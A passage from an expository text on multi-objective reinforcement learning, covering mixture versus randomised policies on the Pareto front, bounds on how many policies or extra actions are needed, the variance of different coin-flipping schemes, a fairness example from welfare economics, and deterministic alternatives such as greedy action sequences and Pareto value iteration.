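The commuter's Pareto front under SER runs from (3, 0), the train and taxi, through (2, 2), the ride app, to (0, 3), the train and walk. (The trip has no discounting, but it always ends within two steps, so the visit counts are finite and the same arguments work.) Suppose the commuter wants (2.5, 1), which requires a fair coin flip between the ride app and the train and taxi. When the weight on time is exactly two thirds, both options and every mixture of them are worth 2, so the planner has no reason to choose (2.5, 1) over any other point on that edge. A slightly higher weight gives the train and taxi, and a slightly lower one gives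 the ride app.

This matters most to a user whose utility is not a weighted sum. In the one-state example, the user who valued the smaller of the two objectives wanted (15, 15). That point maximises the weighted sum only when the weights are equal, and then it ties with every other policy that avoids the third action. An ordinary MDP solver would return a deterministic policy, either "always the first" or "always the second", and both give this user zero utility. Changing the weights doesn't help. With a weight of 0.51 on the first objective, for example, "always the first" gives (30, 0) and has the highest weighted sum, 15.3, compared with 15 for (15, 15).

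Trying many weights and collecting the results doesn't help either. With two objectives, each edge of the front corresponds to a single ratio of weights, which a random sample will almost certainly miss. Li and colleagues give this as a reason why methods that sample weights struggle to reconstruct the exact front. With two objectives, the edges are still easy to recover by finding the corners and joining neighbouring ones with straight lines. With three or more, a list of corners doesn't directly show which of them belong to the same face (a flat part of the boundary), and Li and colleagues note that working this out takes considerable effort.

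### How many policies, and how many extra actions

Mixing the two policies at the ends of an edge can attain any point on that edge. Carathéodory's theorem states that any point of a convex polytope in $k$ dimensions is a weighted average of at most $k+1$ corners. With $k$ objectives, a mixture of at most $k+1$ deterministic stationary policies can therefore attain any achievable value vector. A Pareto-optimal vector lies on the boundary, in a face with at most $k-1$ dimensions, so $k$ policies are enough.

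In the one-state example, attaining (15, 15) requires mixing two fixed rules. The dominated vector (13.3, 13.3) lies in the middle of the triangle, so attaining it requires mixing all three rules.

Luo and Pappas apply the bound to users with nonlinear utilities. If utility rises strictly with each objective, any policy that is best under SER is equivalent to a mixture of at most $k$ Pareto-optimal deterministic policies. The smaller-of-two utility doesn't always rise when one objective does, so the bound holds for at least one best policy but not necessarily all of them. This is because any vector that dominates a best vector is also best for this user, so at least one best vector is on the front.

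We can measure the randomness in a stationary policy by counting the actions it uses beyond one per state. A deterministic policy has no such extra actions. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, consider an agent that maximises one expected discounted reward subject to $M$ constraints on others. If at least one policy satisfies the constraints, some stationary optimal policy uses at most $M$ extra actions in total across all states.

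For $k$ objectives, this means at most $k-1$ extra actions. To reach a Pareto-optimal vector $\mathbf{V}$, we can maximise the first objective while requiring the others to equal their values in $\mathbf{V}$. The maximum is $V_1$, since anything higher would dominate $\mathbf{V}$. The requirements add $k-1$ equations to the flow equations, so by the same count as before, a corner solution has at most $k-1$ positive entries beyond one for each visited state.

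With two objectives, any point on the Pareto front can be reached by a policy that randomises between two actions in at most one state, however many states the problem has. With three objectives, the policy needs at most to randomise between two actions in each of two states, or among three actions in one state. Luo and Pappas write that a policy may have to randomise in up to $k$ states, but counting the equations lowers this bound to $k-1$.

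A stationary policy may still have to randomise repeatedly. Feinberg and Shwartz show that an agent can avoid this by changing its rule over time. Some optimal policy becomes deterministic and stationary after a finite number of steps. Before that, randomisation adds at most $M$ actions in total, and changes over time also add at most $M$. They also prove that policies of this kind, and stationary policies with few extra actions, can be Pareto-optimal.

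For the worker, these three policies all have the value vector (5, 4.5):

| Policy | Use of chance |
| --- | --- |
| Mixture | At the start, choose with equal chance between never retiring and retiring at once |
| Stationary randomised | Every working year, retire with probability 1/11 |
| Eventually deterministic | After six years, retire with probability 0.41, and otherwise retire a year later |

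An even mixture corresponds to a yearly retirement probability of 1/11 rather than 1/2 because someone who never retires faces the decision a discounted total of 10 times, while someone who retires at once faces it only once. Under the mixture, the average discounted counts are therefore 5 for carrying on and 0.5 for retiring, and the replacement formula gives 0.5/5.5 = 1/11.

Denardo and colleagues give a formula for the opposite conversion, from a policy that flips a coin in one state to a mixture of deterministic policies. The weight on the policy that always takes action $a$ in state $s$ is $x(s,a)$ divided by the discounted number of visits that deterministic policy makes to $s$. For the worker, the weights are 5/10 for carrying on and 0.5/1 for retiring, which both equal one half.

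If a stationary policy randomises in several states, with $m$ extra actions in total, Denardo and colleagues show how to split it into a sequence of at most $m+1$ deterministic policies, each of which differs from the next in only one state. The policies in the mixture can therefore be nearly the same, but some of them may have zero weight. For example, take two states with two actions each and a discount factor of one half. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, stays there forever and flips a fair coin at every step to choose its action. We write $p$ and $q$ for the discounted numbers of times that it takes the first action in the two states. Each can be anything from 0 to 1, so the occupancy measures form a square, with the deterministic policies at its corners and the fair-coin policy at its centre. Two opposite corners average to the centre, but they differ in both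 states, so a sequence that changes one state at a time has to pass through a third corner, which gets no weight.

### Neighbouring corners

An edge of the set of occupancy measures has only one degree of freedom, so a policy on it can use a second action in only one state. The policies at the two ends of the edge therefore choose different actions in only that state. Luo and Pappas prove this for average costs. In one of their applications, a sensor with limited energy decides at each step whether to transmit its estimate of a changing quantity. The corners of the front are threshold rules, and the sensor can reach any point on an edge between two of them by randomising in only one state.

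Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the achievable set with discounted rewards, if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The policies at neighbouring corners of the Pareto front then differ in one state, for all transition probabilities and rewards except a set of measure zero.

The square example becomes an exception if the first action has reward (1, 0) and the second has reward (0, 1) in both states. Always taking the first action gives the value vector (2, 0), always taking the second gives (0, 2), and the achievable set is the line segment between them. These two policies are neighbouring corners, but they differ in both states. The policies that take a different action in each state both have the value (1, 1), which is the middle of the segment and so not a corner. This is a coincidence of the numbers. If the first action's reward is (1.1, 0) in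 one of the states, the policy that takes it only there has the value (1.1, 1). This is a corner between (2.1, 0) and (0, 2), so neighbours again differ in one state.

The result greatly narrows the search for the front. With five states and five actions in each, there are 3,125 deterministic stationary policies, but only 20 of them differ from a given policy in exactly one state.

### The smallest possible mixture

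Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) prove in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* that the bound of $k+1$ policies also holds for processes with infinitely many states, provided the processes are certain to end and long runs are uniformly unlikely under all policies. Discounted problems are a special case, since discounting by $\gamma$ has the same effect on averages as stopping with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step.

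Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau also give a formula for the smallest number of deterministic policies in a mixture with a given value vector. Each occupancy measure lies in the interior of exactly one face of the set of occupancy measures, where a corner counts as a face of dimension 0 and the whole set also counts as a face. The smallest number of policies is $p^*+1$, where $p^*$ is the smallest dimension of these faces among all occupancy measures with the given value vector.

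This many policies are always enough, but the square example shows that fewer sometimes are. Suppose the first action gives a reward of (1, 0) in the first state and (0, 1) in the second, and the second action gives zero reward. The value vector is then $(p, q)$, so the centre of the square is the only occupancy measure with the value vector (0.5, 0.5). It lies in the interior of a two-dimensional face, so the formula gives three policies, but an even mixture of two opposite corners attains it. The step that fails is the claim that the whole face lies within the convex hull of the policies in the mixture (the set of all their weighted averages), since here that hull is only a diagonal of the square. The formula is therefore an upper bound. It is exact for most points of the square, because any interior point off the two diagonals needs three corners.

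### Payoffs that are not sums of rewards

Much of this depends on returns being discounted sums, but a small mixture can replace complicated randomness even without that assumption. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) shows that, for $k$ payoffs, a mixture of at most $k+1$ deterministic policies can match the expected payoffs of any policy. Each payoff can be almost any function of the whole run, such as whether the agent ever reaches a goal or whether its total cost stays below a limit. The only substantial condition is that each payoff has a finite expectation under every policy.

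In one example, a commuter can cycle or try to take a train during a strike. If the train doesn't leave, the commuter can try again or give up and cycle. The two payoffs are the probability of arriving within 40 time units and the expected travel time. No deterministic policy achieves both a probability above 90% and an expected time below 27, but a mixture of two deterministic policies does. The commuter chooses at random between retrying the train until it leaves and trying it twice before cycling.

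The commuter can try the train exactly twice only by counting attempts. In this general setting, the deterministic policies in the mixture may need memory, and the replacement formula no longer removes it. An occupancy measure records how often the commuter tries the train on average, which does not determine how often the trip exceeds the limit.

The proof's main idea is to settle all the coin flips before the run begins. Once every outcome is fixed, the agent follows a deterministic policy. The expected payoff of any randomised policy is therefore an average of the expected payoffs of deterministic policies, possibly uncountably many. For instance, flipping a fair coin at every step is equivalent to drawing one infinite sequence of heads and tails at the start. Finite mixtures can always approximate the average of a set of vectors, and Main and Randour show that when expectations are finite,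 a finite mixture can match it exactly. Carathéodory's theorem then limits the number of policies needed to $k+1$.

With only one payoff, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any given randomised one, so randomness is useful only for balancing several payoffs. Under ESR, the utility of each run's return is a single payoff, so a user with a known utility does not need a randomised policy, although the deterministic policy may have to depend on the run's history.

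The achievable set is still convex, but it need not be a polytope. In one of Main and Randour's examples, two objectives with different discount factors give it infinitely many corners.

The condition of finite expectations matters too. Main and Randour describe an agent that can wait in one state, collecting an undiscounted reward of 1 per step, or leave for a goal where it earns nothing more. The two payoffs are the probability of reaching the goal and the total reward. A deterministic policy either leaves after some number of steps, with a finite total, or waits forever and never reaches the goal. A randomised policy can leave after 1 step with probability 1/2, after 2 steps with probability 1/4, after 4 steps with probability 1/8, and so on. It is certain to reach the goal, and its expected total is infinite because each of these cases adds 1/2. No finite mixture of deterministic policies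 achieves both. If the mixture includes waiting forever, the agent may never reach the goal, and if it doesn't, the expected total is finite. A finite mixture can, however, reach the goal with certainty and have an arbitrarily large expected total.

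## Does it matter whether the coin is flipped once or at every step?

Whether the coin is flipped once or at every step makes no difference to a user who cares only about average returns (SER). A mixture policy, which flips once, and a stationary randomised policy, which flips at every step, can have the same value vector. However, a single run can look very different under the two policies, and converting one into the other is error-prone.

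### Which policies to mix

Roijers and colleagues credit mixture policies to Vamplew, Dazeley, Barker and Kelarev (2009), who studied tasks that an agent repeats many times for a user who looks at the average return. They built their mixtures from deterministic policies found by ordinary reinforcement learning on weighted sums of the rewards, which finds corners of the Pareto front. In their experiments, mixtures matched users' preferences better than methods limited to deterministic policies could.

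Some pairs of corners aren't worth mixing. The commuter's front has corners at (3, 0) for the train and taxi, (2, 2) for the ride app and (0, 3) for the train and walk. Suppose the commuter wants to save 2.4 points of time on average, and as much money as possible. Taking the train and taxi on 40% of mornings and the app on the rest saves 2.4 points of time and 1.2 of money. Taking the train and taxi on 80% of mornings and the train and walk on 20% saves the same amount of time but only 0.6 points of money. The line between these two ends of the front passes below the app's (2, 2), so for any mixture of the two ends, there is a mixture including the app that saves more time and more money.

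*Solution sets*, a page of online notes on multi-objective reinforcement learning, gives the rule from the 2009 work that a mixture is undominated if and only if its base policies are neighbours on the convex hull of the front. This is because a Pareto-optimal mixture maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. The mixture's weighted sum is an average of its base policies' weighted sums, so it can equal the maximum only if each of theirs does. All the base policies must therefore be best under the same weights. For example, with a weight of two thirds on time, the taxi and the app are both worth 2, but the walk is worth only 1.

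(With three or more objectives, "neighbours" is slightly too strict. Opposite corners of a square face are best under the same weights even though no edge joins them, so mixing them wastes nothing.)

A deterministic policy that is not best under any positive weights therefore never belongs in an undominated mixture, even if no other deterministic policy dominates it. *Solution sets* concludes that searching for such policies is wasted effort when the user accepts mixtures. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends learning with weighted sums for users who accept stochastic or non-stationary policies.

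An agent doesn't always have to flip the coin at the start. Li and colleagues found that the policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in only one state. When they do, the agent can wait until it first reaches that state, flip the coin there, and remember the result for later visits.

### Equal averages, unequal runs

In the one-state problem, the agent can earn (3, 0) or (0, 3) at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, here are three ways to divide its effort evenly:

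| Method | Average return | Standard deviation per objective | A single run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One coin at the start | (15, 15) | 15 | (30, 0) or (0, 30) |
| A coin at every step | (15, 15) | 3.4 | usually between 8 and 22 on each objective |
| Taking turns | (15.8, 14.2) | 0 | always (15.8, 14.2) |

Taking turns is a simple method related to steering. *Reinforcement learning of pareto-optimal multiobjective policies using steering* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2015) describes steering as a non-stationary combination of deterministic stationary policies.

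The standard deviation measures how far a run's total typically lies from the average. With one coin at the start, every run misses the average by exactly 15. With a coin at every step, the flip at step $t$ adds either 0 or $3\gamma^t$ to the first objective, which has a variance of $(1.5\gamma^t)^2$. The flips are independent, so their variances add up:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1.5\,\gamma^t)^2 = \frac{2.25}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 11.8 .$$

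The standard deviation is about 3.4. The first flip alone accounts for 19% of the variance because discounting gives early steps the most weight.

A more patient agent gets steadier results from repeated flips. As a fraction of the average, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}},$$

which is 23% at a discount factor of 0.9 and 7% at 0.99. With one coin at the start, it is 100% at every discount factor.

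With the smaller-of-two utility, flipping the coin once at the start and flipping it at every step are both worth 15 under SER, while taking turns is worth 14.2 and ranks last. If the user instead applies the same utility to each run (ESR), taking turns is still worth 14.2 but ranks first, since flipping at every step is worth about 12.2 and flipping once is worth 0.

Repeated flips even out less when a choice is hard to undo. The worker who wanted the value vector (5, 4.5) had three ways to get it. Choosing at the start between never retiring and retiring at once gives an income with a standard deviation of 5. Retiring with probability 1/11 every year lowers this only to about 3.1, because one unlucky flip still ends the worker's career. Waiting six years, then randomizing only between retiring then and a year later, lowers it to about 0.3. In the single-choice problem of Chatterjee and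 colleagues, flipping once and flipping at every step are equivalent, because only the first flip has any effect.

Flipping a single coin at the start can also make the result less variable, because one flip can coordinate later choices. Suppose someone ordering two courses wants one sweet and one savoury. If they flip once to choose between "sweet, then savoury" and "savoury, then sweet", they get one of each every time. Flipping a new coin for each course gives them two of the same kind half the time.

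How often to flip also depends on the period over which the user judges the results. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes commuters who care about a monthly travel budget. In its example, someone travelling alone pays 20 for a taxi that takes 10 units of time, or 5 for a train that takes 30. Suppose this commuter makes 20 trips a month, has a budget of 300 and wants to use both equally. The average cost is 250 a month whether they flip once a month, flip before each trip or alternate. If they flip once a month, they pay either 400 or 100, so they exceed the budget in half of all months. If they flip before each trip, they exceed it only when at least 14 of the 20 flips select the taxi, which happens in about 6% of months. If they alternate, they pay exactly 250 every month and never exceed it.

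Rădulescu and colleagues treat the monthly budget as a case for SER. That works as an approximation if the month's total stays near its expected value. It does when the commuter flips the coin before each trip, but not when they flip it once a month.

A planner who compares only value vectors misses these differences. *Distributional multiobjective decision making* proposes comparing the distributions of policies' returns instead, and its learning method uses only those distributions to decide which policies to discard. A risk-averse user can then choose between two policies with the same average returns.

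### Turning one kind of coin into the other

Main and Randour use game-theory terms. A policy that flips a coin once at the start is a *mixed* strategy, and one that flips at every step is a *behavioural* strategy, even if its odds depend on the run so far. By Kuhn's theorem, any strategy of either kind has an equivalent of the other kind with the same probabilities over entire runs, so the returns have the same spread as well as the same average.

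In the one-state problem, a behavioural strategy can imitate a single coin flip at the start by choosing its first action at random and then repeating that action forever. This requires memory, because the state does not record what the agent did before.

In the other direction, a coin flipped once needs far more policies to imitate a coin flipped at every step. A mixture of finitely many deterministic policies can produce only finitely many different runs in this problem, while a coin flipped at every step produces infinitely many, each with probability zero. Main and Randour point out that a mixture needs uncountably many deterministic policies to copy such a coin, and that infinitely many of these need infinite memory. For any policy, a small mixture can match its averages but generally not its spread.

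An agent that uses a behavioural strategy to imitate a mixture has to work out which of the mixed policies it could still be following. If it has just taken the first action, the probability that it is following "always the second" drops to zero. An agent without memory knows only its current state. People who combine policies sometimes forget that even this can be informative, because some policies visit a state more often than others.

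### Averaging action probabilities is not mixing

In a two-step example without discounting, going left from the start leads to a room where only left gives a reward, (1, 0). Going right leads to a room where only right gives a reward, (0, 1). "Always left" therefore has the value vector (1, 0) and "always right" has (0, 1), so choosing between them with one fair coin flip at the start has the value vector (0.5, 0.5).

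Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives a stationary policy that goes left or right with equal chance in every state. An agent following it enters the left room half the time and then goes left in only half of those cases, so it collects the first reward in a quarter of runs. It collects the second reward equally often, by the same reasoning on the right. Its value vector is therefore (0.25, 0.25), half of what the mixture achieves on each objective.

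The replacement formula fixes the problem by weighting each policy by how often it visits a state. Only "always left" ever visits the left room, so the agent always goes left there, and likewise it always goes right in the right room. Only the first choice remains random, and the value vector is (0.5, 0.5) again.

The loss grows with the number of choices that have to agree. If the agent had to go the same way ten times in a row to receive a reward, it would get each reward with probability 1/1024 under naive averaging, but still with probability 1/2 under the mixture.

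The error is easy to miss because it does no harm in the one-state problem, where all policies visit the only state equally often. For the worker, averaging "never retire" and "retire at once" means retiring with probability one half every year, which has the value vector (0.91, 8.18) instead of (5, 4.5). This is still on the Pareto front, but it is the wrong trade-off for someone who asked for an even split between the two plans, because it makes the career very short.

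Naive averaging stays on the front if, in every state, both policies choose an action that is best under the same positive weights, because any random choice between such actions is also best under those weights. The worker's two policies meet this condition. "Always left" fails it in the right room, where going left earns no reward. This doesn't lower the return of "always left" on its own, because it never enters the right room, but the averaged policy does. If both policies chose a best action under the shared weights in both rooms, they would differ only at the start, and averaging them would give (0.5, 0.5).

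Roijers and colleagues report that Wakuta (1999) used stationary randomisation between fixed rules, instead of mixtures, to show that the corners are enough to produce the whole front. According to *Solution sets*, the probability of choosing each rule is the same in all states. Such a policy can reach the intended point, but its probabilities generally differ from the mixture's. In the worker example, the probability is 1/11 instead of the mixture's 1/2.

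*Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in MDPs* adds up multiples of the base policies' occupancy measures and normalises the sum in each state to get action probabilities, instead of averaging the base policies' action probabilities directly. The sum need not be an occupancy measure, but normalising it still produces a policy.

### After the coin has landed

An agent that plans under SER may later have a reason to ignore the result of its own coin flip. Suppose the user wants the smaller of the two averages to be as large as possible, and the agent plans to flip once between always taking the first action and always taking the second. Before the flip, the plan has the value vector (15, 15) and a utility of 15. If the coin selects the first action, following the plan then gives (30, 0), which has a utility of 0. If the agent re-evaluates its options after the flip, it finds that flipping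 again is better by 15.

Economists illustrate the same problem with a mother who has one treat and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter or her son, but strictly prefers to flip a coin. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* attributes the example to Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, and Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. If each child's chance of a treat is an objective, the two certain outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coin gives (0.5, 0.5) on average. The mother's preference fits SER with the smaller-of-two utility, which is 0 for either certain outcome and 0.5 for the coin.

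Diamond was objecting to Harsanyi's argument, in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. A weighted sum cannot rank the coin flip above both direct gifts. If giving the treat to either child is worth 0.5, any lottery between them is also worth 0.5. Diamond thought that this left out fairness, since only the coin gives both children a chance. ESR also leaves out fairness if the outcome records only who gets the treat, because the coin's value is then an average of the two gifts' utilities, which cannot exceed the larger one.

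The mother faces a problem when the coin lands in the daughter's favour and the son asks for another flip. There is an argument for granting his request.

1. Before the flip, she strictly prefers a fair coin to giving the treat to either child directly.
2. After the flip, she still has the treat and the same options: give it to her daughter, give it to her son, or flip again.
3. She judges her options only by what can still happen, so the chance that her son had a moment ago no longer counts.
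4. Her preferences have not changed.
5. Therefore she strictly prefers to flip again.

The same reasoning applies after every later flip, so she never hands over the treat, and both children end up with nothing. If she had given it to either child, that child would have been better off and the other no worse off. Critics of preferences like hers use such cases to argue that she does badly by her own standards.

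Someone who accepts expected utility theory can reject the first premise and say that she should never have preferred the coin. But this would rule out even very weak requirements of fairness before the outcome is known, because *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that they conflict with the theory's independence axiom. That axiom implies that someone indifferent between two outcomes must also be indifferent between either of them and a lottery over both.

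Machina rejects the third premise. He thinks a risk that someone has already borne can still matter, even if the risked outcome never happened. When the mother refuses the son another chance, she may take into account that he already had one.

SER, as usually defined, judges the whole plan from the start, which gives the same answer. The plan "flip, and flip once more if my daughter wins" gives the treat to the daughter with probability 1/4 and to the son with probability 3/4, so its utility is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for obeying the first flip. The son is in effect asking for a biased coin. If the mother promised to flip again whoever won, the chances would be equal, but she would gain nothing over a single flip.

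Committing to the result of a coin flip is easier to justify when the agent repeats the task many times. If a commuter flips a coin and gets the taxi this morning, the other result will come up on other mornings, and the user cares about the average over all of them. The mother has only one treat to give, so there are no other flips to average over. She also has to decide when the plan starts, because if her son got last week's treat, a plan that started then might give this one to her daughter without a flip.

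*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends agents whose preferences have this structure against the charge that they do badly by their own standards. If the mother values a fair lottery for its own sake, her behavior over time does not show that she is irrational.

The mother's values can also be included in the description of the outcome. She may prefer "my daughter got the treat after a fair flip" to "my daughter got the treat because I chose her". Once she has flipped the coin, another flip adds no fairness, so she has no reason to flip again. An MDP can represent this only if the state records whether a fair flip has taken place.

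Flipping at every step reduces the conflict but does not remove it. In the one-state problem, suppose the coin has just selected the first action. If the agent takes that action and goes back to flipping at the next step, its value vector is (16.5, 13.5), with a utility of 13.5. Flipping again before acting would give it a utility of 15, so disobeying the coin looks better by 1.5. With a single flip at the start, the difference was 15.

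An agent can also avoid the conflict by using the smaller-of-two utility only to choose the plan, and weights to carry it out. With equal weights, the chosen plan, (15, 15), scores the same as each policy in its mixture. After the coin has landed, the agent therefore loses nothing under these weights by following the result, and gains nothing by flipping again. The same holds for any Pareto-optimal mixture, because all its policies are best under the same weights, and each remains best under those weights in every state it reaches.

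In the mother's case, this means choosing the odds as Diamond would and then handing over the treat as Harsanyi would.

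## What if coin flips are not allowed?

Many people don't want an agent to make important decisions at random, even if this would improve average results. Roijers and colleagues see no reason to exclude stochastic policies in most applications, except in clinical treatment, where flipping a coin may be unethical. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, similarly object to choosing randomly between a very effective drug with severe side effects and a mild drug that barely works, because no individual patient gets the average result. In the reservoir example, Hayes and colleagues reject any stochastic policy that might open the dam and drain all the water, because this would be catastrophic for the nearby town even if the policy's other outcomes were optimal.

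Some objections to randomized policies concern the policy itself rather than its outcomes. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) points out that randomness makes runs hard to reproduce and therefore hard to debug, and that a manufacturer wants all its products to have the same design. *A Bi-Objective MDP Design approach to redundancy allocation with dynamic maintenance* (Fairley, Shone and colleagues, 2025) uses only deterministic policies to plan repairs for a system with spare components, because people may distrust random decisions about whether to repair something.

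Some of these are weak reasons to ban coins. The medical objection is to judging a treatment by its averages (SER), and a doctor who applies a known utility to each patient's outcome (ESR) doesn't need a coin. In the dam example, a deterministic policy could also empty the reservoir after unlucky weather, so it would make more sense to forbid an empty reservoir than to ban coins. An engineer who records the random numbers can replay a run exactly. The objections about trust and identical products are harder to answer.

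Under SER, banning coin flips can also make every objective worse. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a mission with two objectives, success and time. Choosing randomly between two deterministic policies, with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35, gives an average return of (0.9025, −13.225), which is better on both objectives than a third deterministic policy. The paper adds that a user may still prefer the third policy because its results are more consistent.

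### Using time instead of a coin

If the agent faces the same choice at every step, a suitable sequence of actions can match the coin's expected return exactly. In White's one-state problem with a discount factor of 0.9, strict alternation only comes close to the fair coin's (15, 15). The steps have weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. To reach (15, 15), the agent must take the first action at steps whose weights add up to 5, and the second action at all the others.

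The agent can find such steps with a greedy rule. It takes the first action whenever the current step's weight is at most what remains of the 5, and otherwise takes the second.

| Steps | Action | Weight still owed to the first action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 6 | first | 0.3144 |
| 7 to 11 | second | 0.3144 |
| 12 | first | 0.0006 |
| 13 to 71 | second | 0.0006 |
| 72 | first | 0.00004 |

The twelfth step has a weight of 0.3138, so it barely fits. By then the first objective has reached 14.998, and the remaining steps bring it to exactly 15 in the limit.

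The rule works for any split between two actions if the discount factor is at least one half. Let $p$ be the share of the remaining weight that should go to the first action. The current step carries a share of $1-\gamma$. After this step, the share becomes

$$\frac{p-(1-\gamma)}{\gamma} \ \text{ if } p \ge 1-\gamma, \qquad \frac{p}{\gamma} \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

In the first case the agent takes the first action, and the new share is between 0 and 1 because $p$ was. In the second case $p$ is below $1-\gamma$, which is at most $\gamma$, so the new share is below 1. The remaining steps can therefore always provide the share still needed, up to an error that shrinks to zero.

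When the discount factor is below one half, a deterministic policy cannot achieve some splits between two actions. At 0.4, the first step carries 60% of the total discounted weight, so the action taken at that step gets at least 60% and the other gets at most 40%.

Under ESR, the greedy sequence is better than a coin flipped at every step for a user who wants the smaller of the two objectives to be as large as possible. Every run of the sequence gives exactly (15, 15), so its utility stays at 15, while the coin's utility falls below 15.

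With $K$ actions, a sequence can produce any split if $\gamma \ge 1 - 1/K$. At each step, the agent takes the action with the largest remaining share. As fractions of the total remaining, the shares add up to 1, so the largest is at least $1/K$, which is enough to cover the current step's share of $1-\gamma$. With $k$ objectives, a Pareto-optimal vector in a one-state problem needs at most $k$ different actions, so $\gamma \ge 1 - 1/k$ is enough however many actions there are.

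Game theorists use such sequences in repeated games, where each player's payoff corresponds to an objective. They usually credit the idea to Sorin (1986). In *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, Fudenberg and Maskin first let the players coordinate with a public random signal, then show that their results don't require it. Their 1991 paper, *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, proves that players can do without the signal if the discount factor is close enough to 1. Any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what that player can secure alone can then arise in equilibrium.

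A game is more demanding than an MDP because each player must be willing to continue at every stage. After six steps of the greedy sequence, the rest of the run is worth only (1.8, 28.2), counted from that point, so a player who receives the first objective might refuse to continue. The largest-share rule takes the actions in the order first, second, second, first, second, first, first and so on, and it also gives exactly (15, 15). It avoids the problem because the rest of the run is worth between 13.3 and 16.7 on each objective at every stage.

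None of this helps if the agent can't repeat the choice. In the single-choice problem of Chatterjee and colleagues, a deterministic policy still gets only (9, 0) or (0, 9). The worker can choose when to retire, getting (4.69, 4.78) after six years or (5.22, 4.30) after seven, but no deterministic plan gives the (5, 4.5) that a coin would. An even split can also be impossible if the choice recurs too rarely. If it recurs only every tenth step, each choice has just $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, times the weight of the one before. An even split needs a ratio of at least 0.5, which requires a discount factor of at least 0.933 per step.

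### Using the environment's own noise

Suppose the agent in the single-choice problem first sees a thermometer reading, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1 and has no effect on the rewards. The rule "left if the reading is below one half, otherwise right" assigns one action to each state, so it is deterministic, and its value vector is (4.5, 4.5). Other thresholds give all the other splits.

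Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, prove a general result of this kind. An MDP is atomless if no single state has a positive probability of being the starting state, or of being the next state after any state and action. In an atomless discounted MDP with finitely many bounded reward functions and a given starting distribution, every policy, including randomised and history-dependent ones, has the same value vector as some deterministic stationary policy.

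A threshold may not be enough if the reading also affects the rewards. Say that going left earns $2y$ on the first objective when the reading is $y$, and going right always earns 1 on the second. A fair coin gives (0.5, 0.5) on average. Going left below one half gives only (0.25, 0.5), because the low readings are the ones where left earns little. Going left when the reading is between one quarter and three quarters gives exactly (0.5, 0.5). (Going left above one half gives (0.75, 0.5), which beats the coin, but the theorem says that a deterministic rule can match every policy, good or bad.)

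For a single step, the result follows from Lyapunov's convexity theorem, and a counting argument shows why it holds. Suppose there are $d$ objectives and a policy randomises between two actions over some range of readings. We can cut the range into $d+1$ pieces and slightly raise the probability of the first action in some pieces while lowering it in others. Keeping all $d$ averages fixed imposes $d$ linear equations on the $d+1$ adjustments, so some nonzero adjustment works. The policy therefore lies midway between two others with the same value vector, as in the argument about the corners of the set of occupancy measures. This means a corner of the set of policies with this value vector can't randomise, except on readings with total probability zero, and such corners exist. The argument fails in a finite problem because a single state can't be cut into pieces.

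Over many steps, changing the action in some states also changes which states the agent visits later. Feinberg and Piunovskiy had already proved a version in which the deterministic rule may change over time, and describe the stationary case as much harder. Their proof shows that one can move continuously from the occupancy measure of any deterministic stationary policy to that of any other, then uses induction on the number of objectives.

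*On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) gives two new proofs of the theorem, one based on corners, and extends it to more general state spaces. It also shows that without the atomless condition, it is enough to choose at random in each state among the actions of $d+1$ deterministic stationary rules, with probabilities that may depend on the state.

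A rule based on noise resolves some objections to coin flips but not others. An engineer can reproduce every decision, because the same state always leads to the same action. But a patient whose treatment depends on the third decimal place of a blood test has little reason to prefer that to a coin flip. The results also vary as much as they would with a coin, since a run of the single-choice problem still ends with (9, 0) or (0, 9).

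### Planning with sets of vectors

Without coins, planning also takes more work. With one reward, a planner can store a single number for each state and action. With several rewards and only deterministic policies, it has to store a whole set of vectors, because any of them might be part of the trade-off that the user eventually chooses. White's 1982 algorithm, now known as Pareto value iteration, updates these sets by

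$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathrm{ND}\Bigl(\bigoplus_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \bigcup_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr).$$

The union collects all the vectors available in the next state $s'$. The symbol $\bigoplus$ means taking every combination of one vector per possible next state and averaging the vectors in each combination, weighted by the probabilities of those states. ND removes the dominated vectors.

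The sets can grow very fast. In the one-state problem with only the first two actions, each update doubles the number of vectors, so the set has more than a million after 20 updates. None of these vectors dominates another, because all action sequences of the same length have the same total across the two objectives. If coin flips are allowed, a planner needs only the two corners.

Pareto Q-learning, by Van Moffaert and Nowé, learns such sets from experience, without being given the transition probabilities. Ordinary Q-learning moves one estimate towards another after each step, but with sets it is unclear which old vector to move towards which new one. Pareto Q-learning therefore stores the average immediate reward separately from the set of undominated future vectors, and adds them only when needed. If the next state is random, it also records how often each possible next state occurs.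 Van Moffaert and Nowé argue that the method converges but don't give a formal proof.

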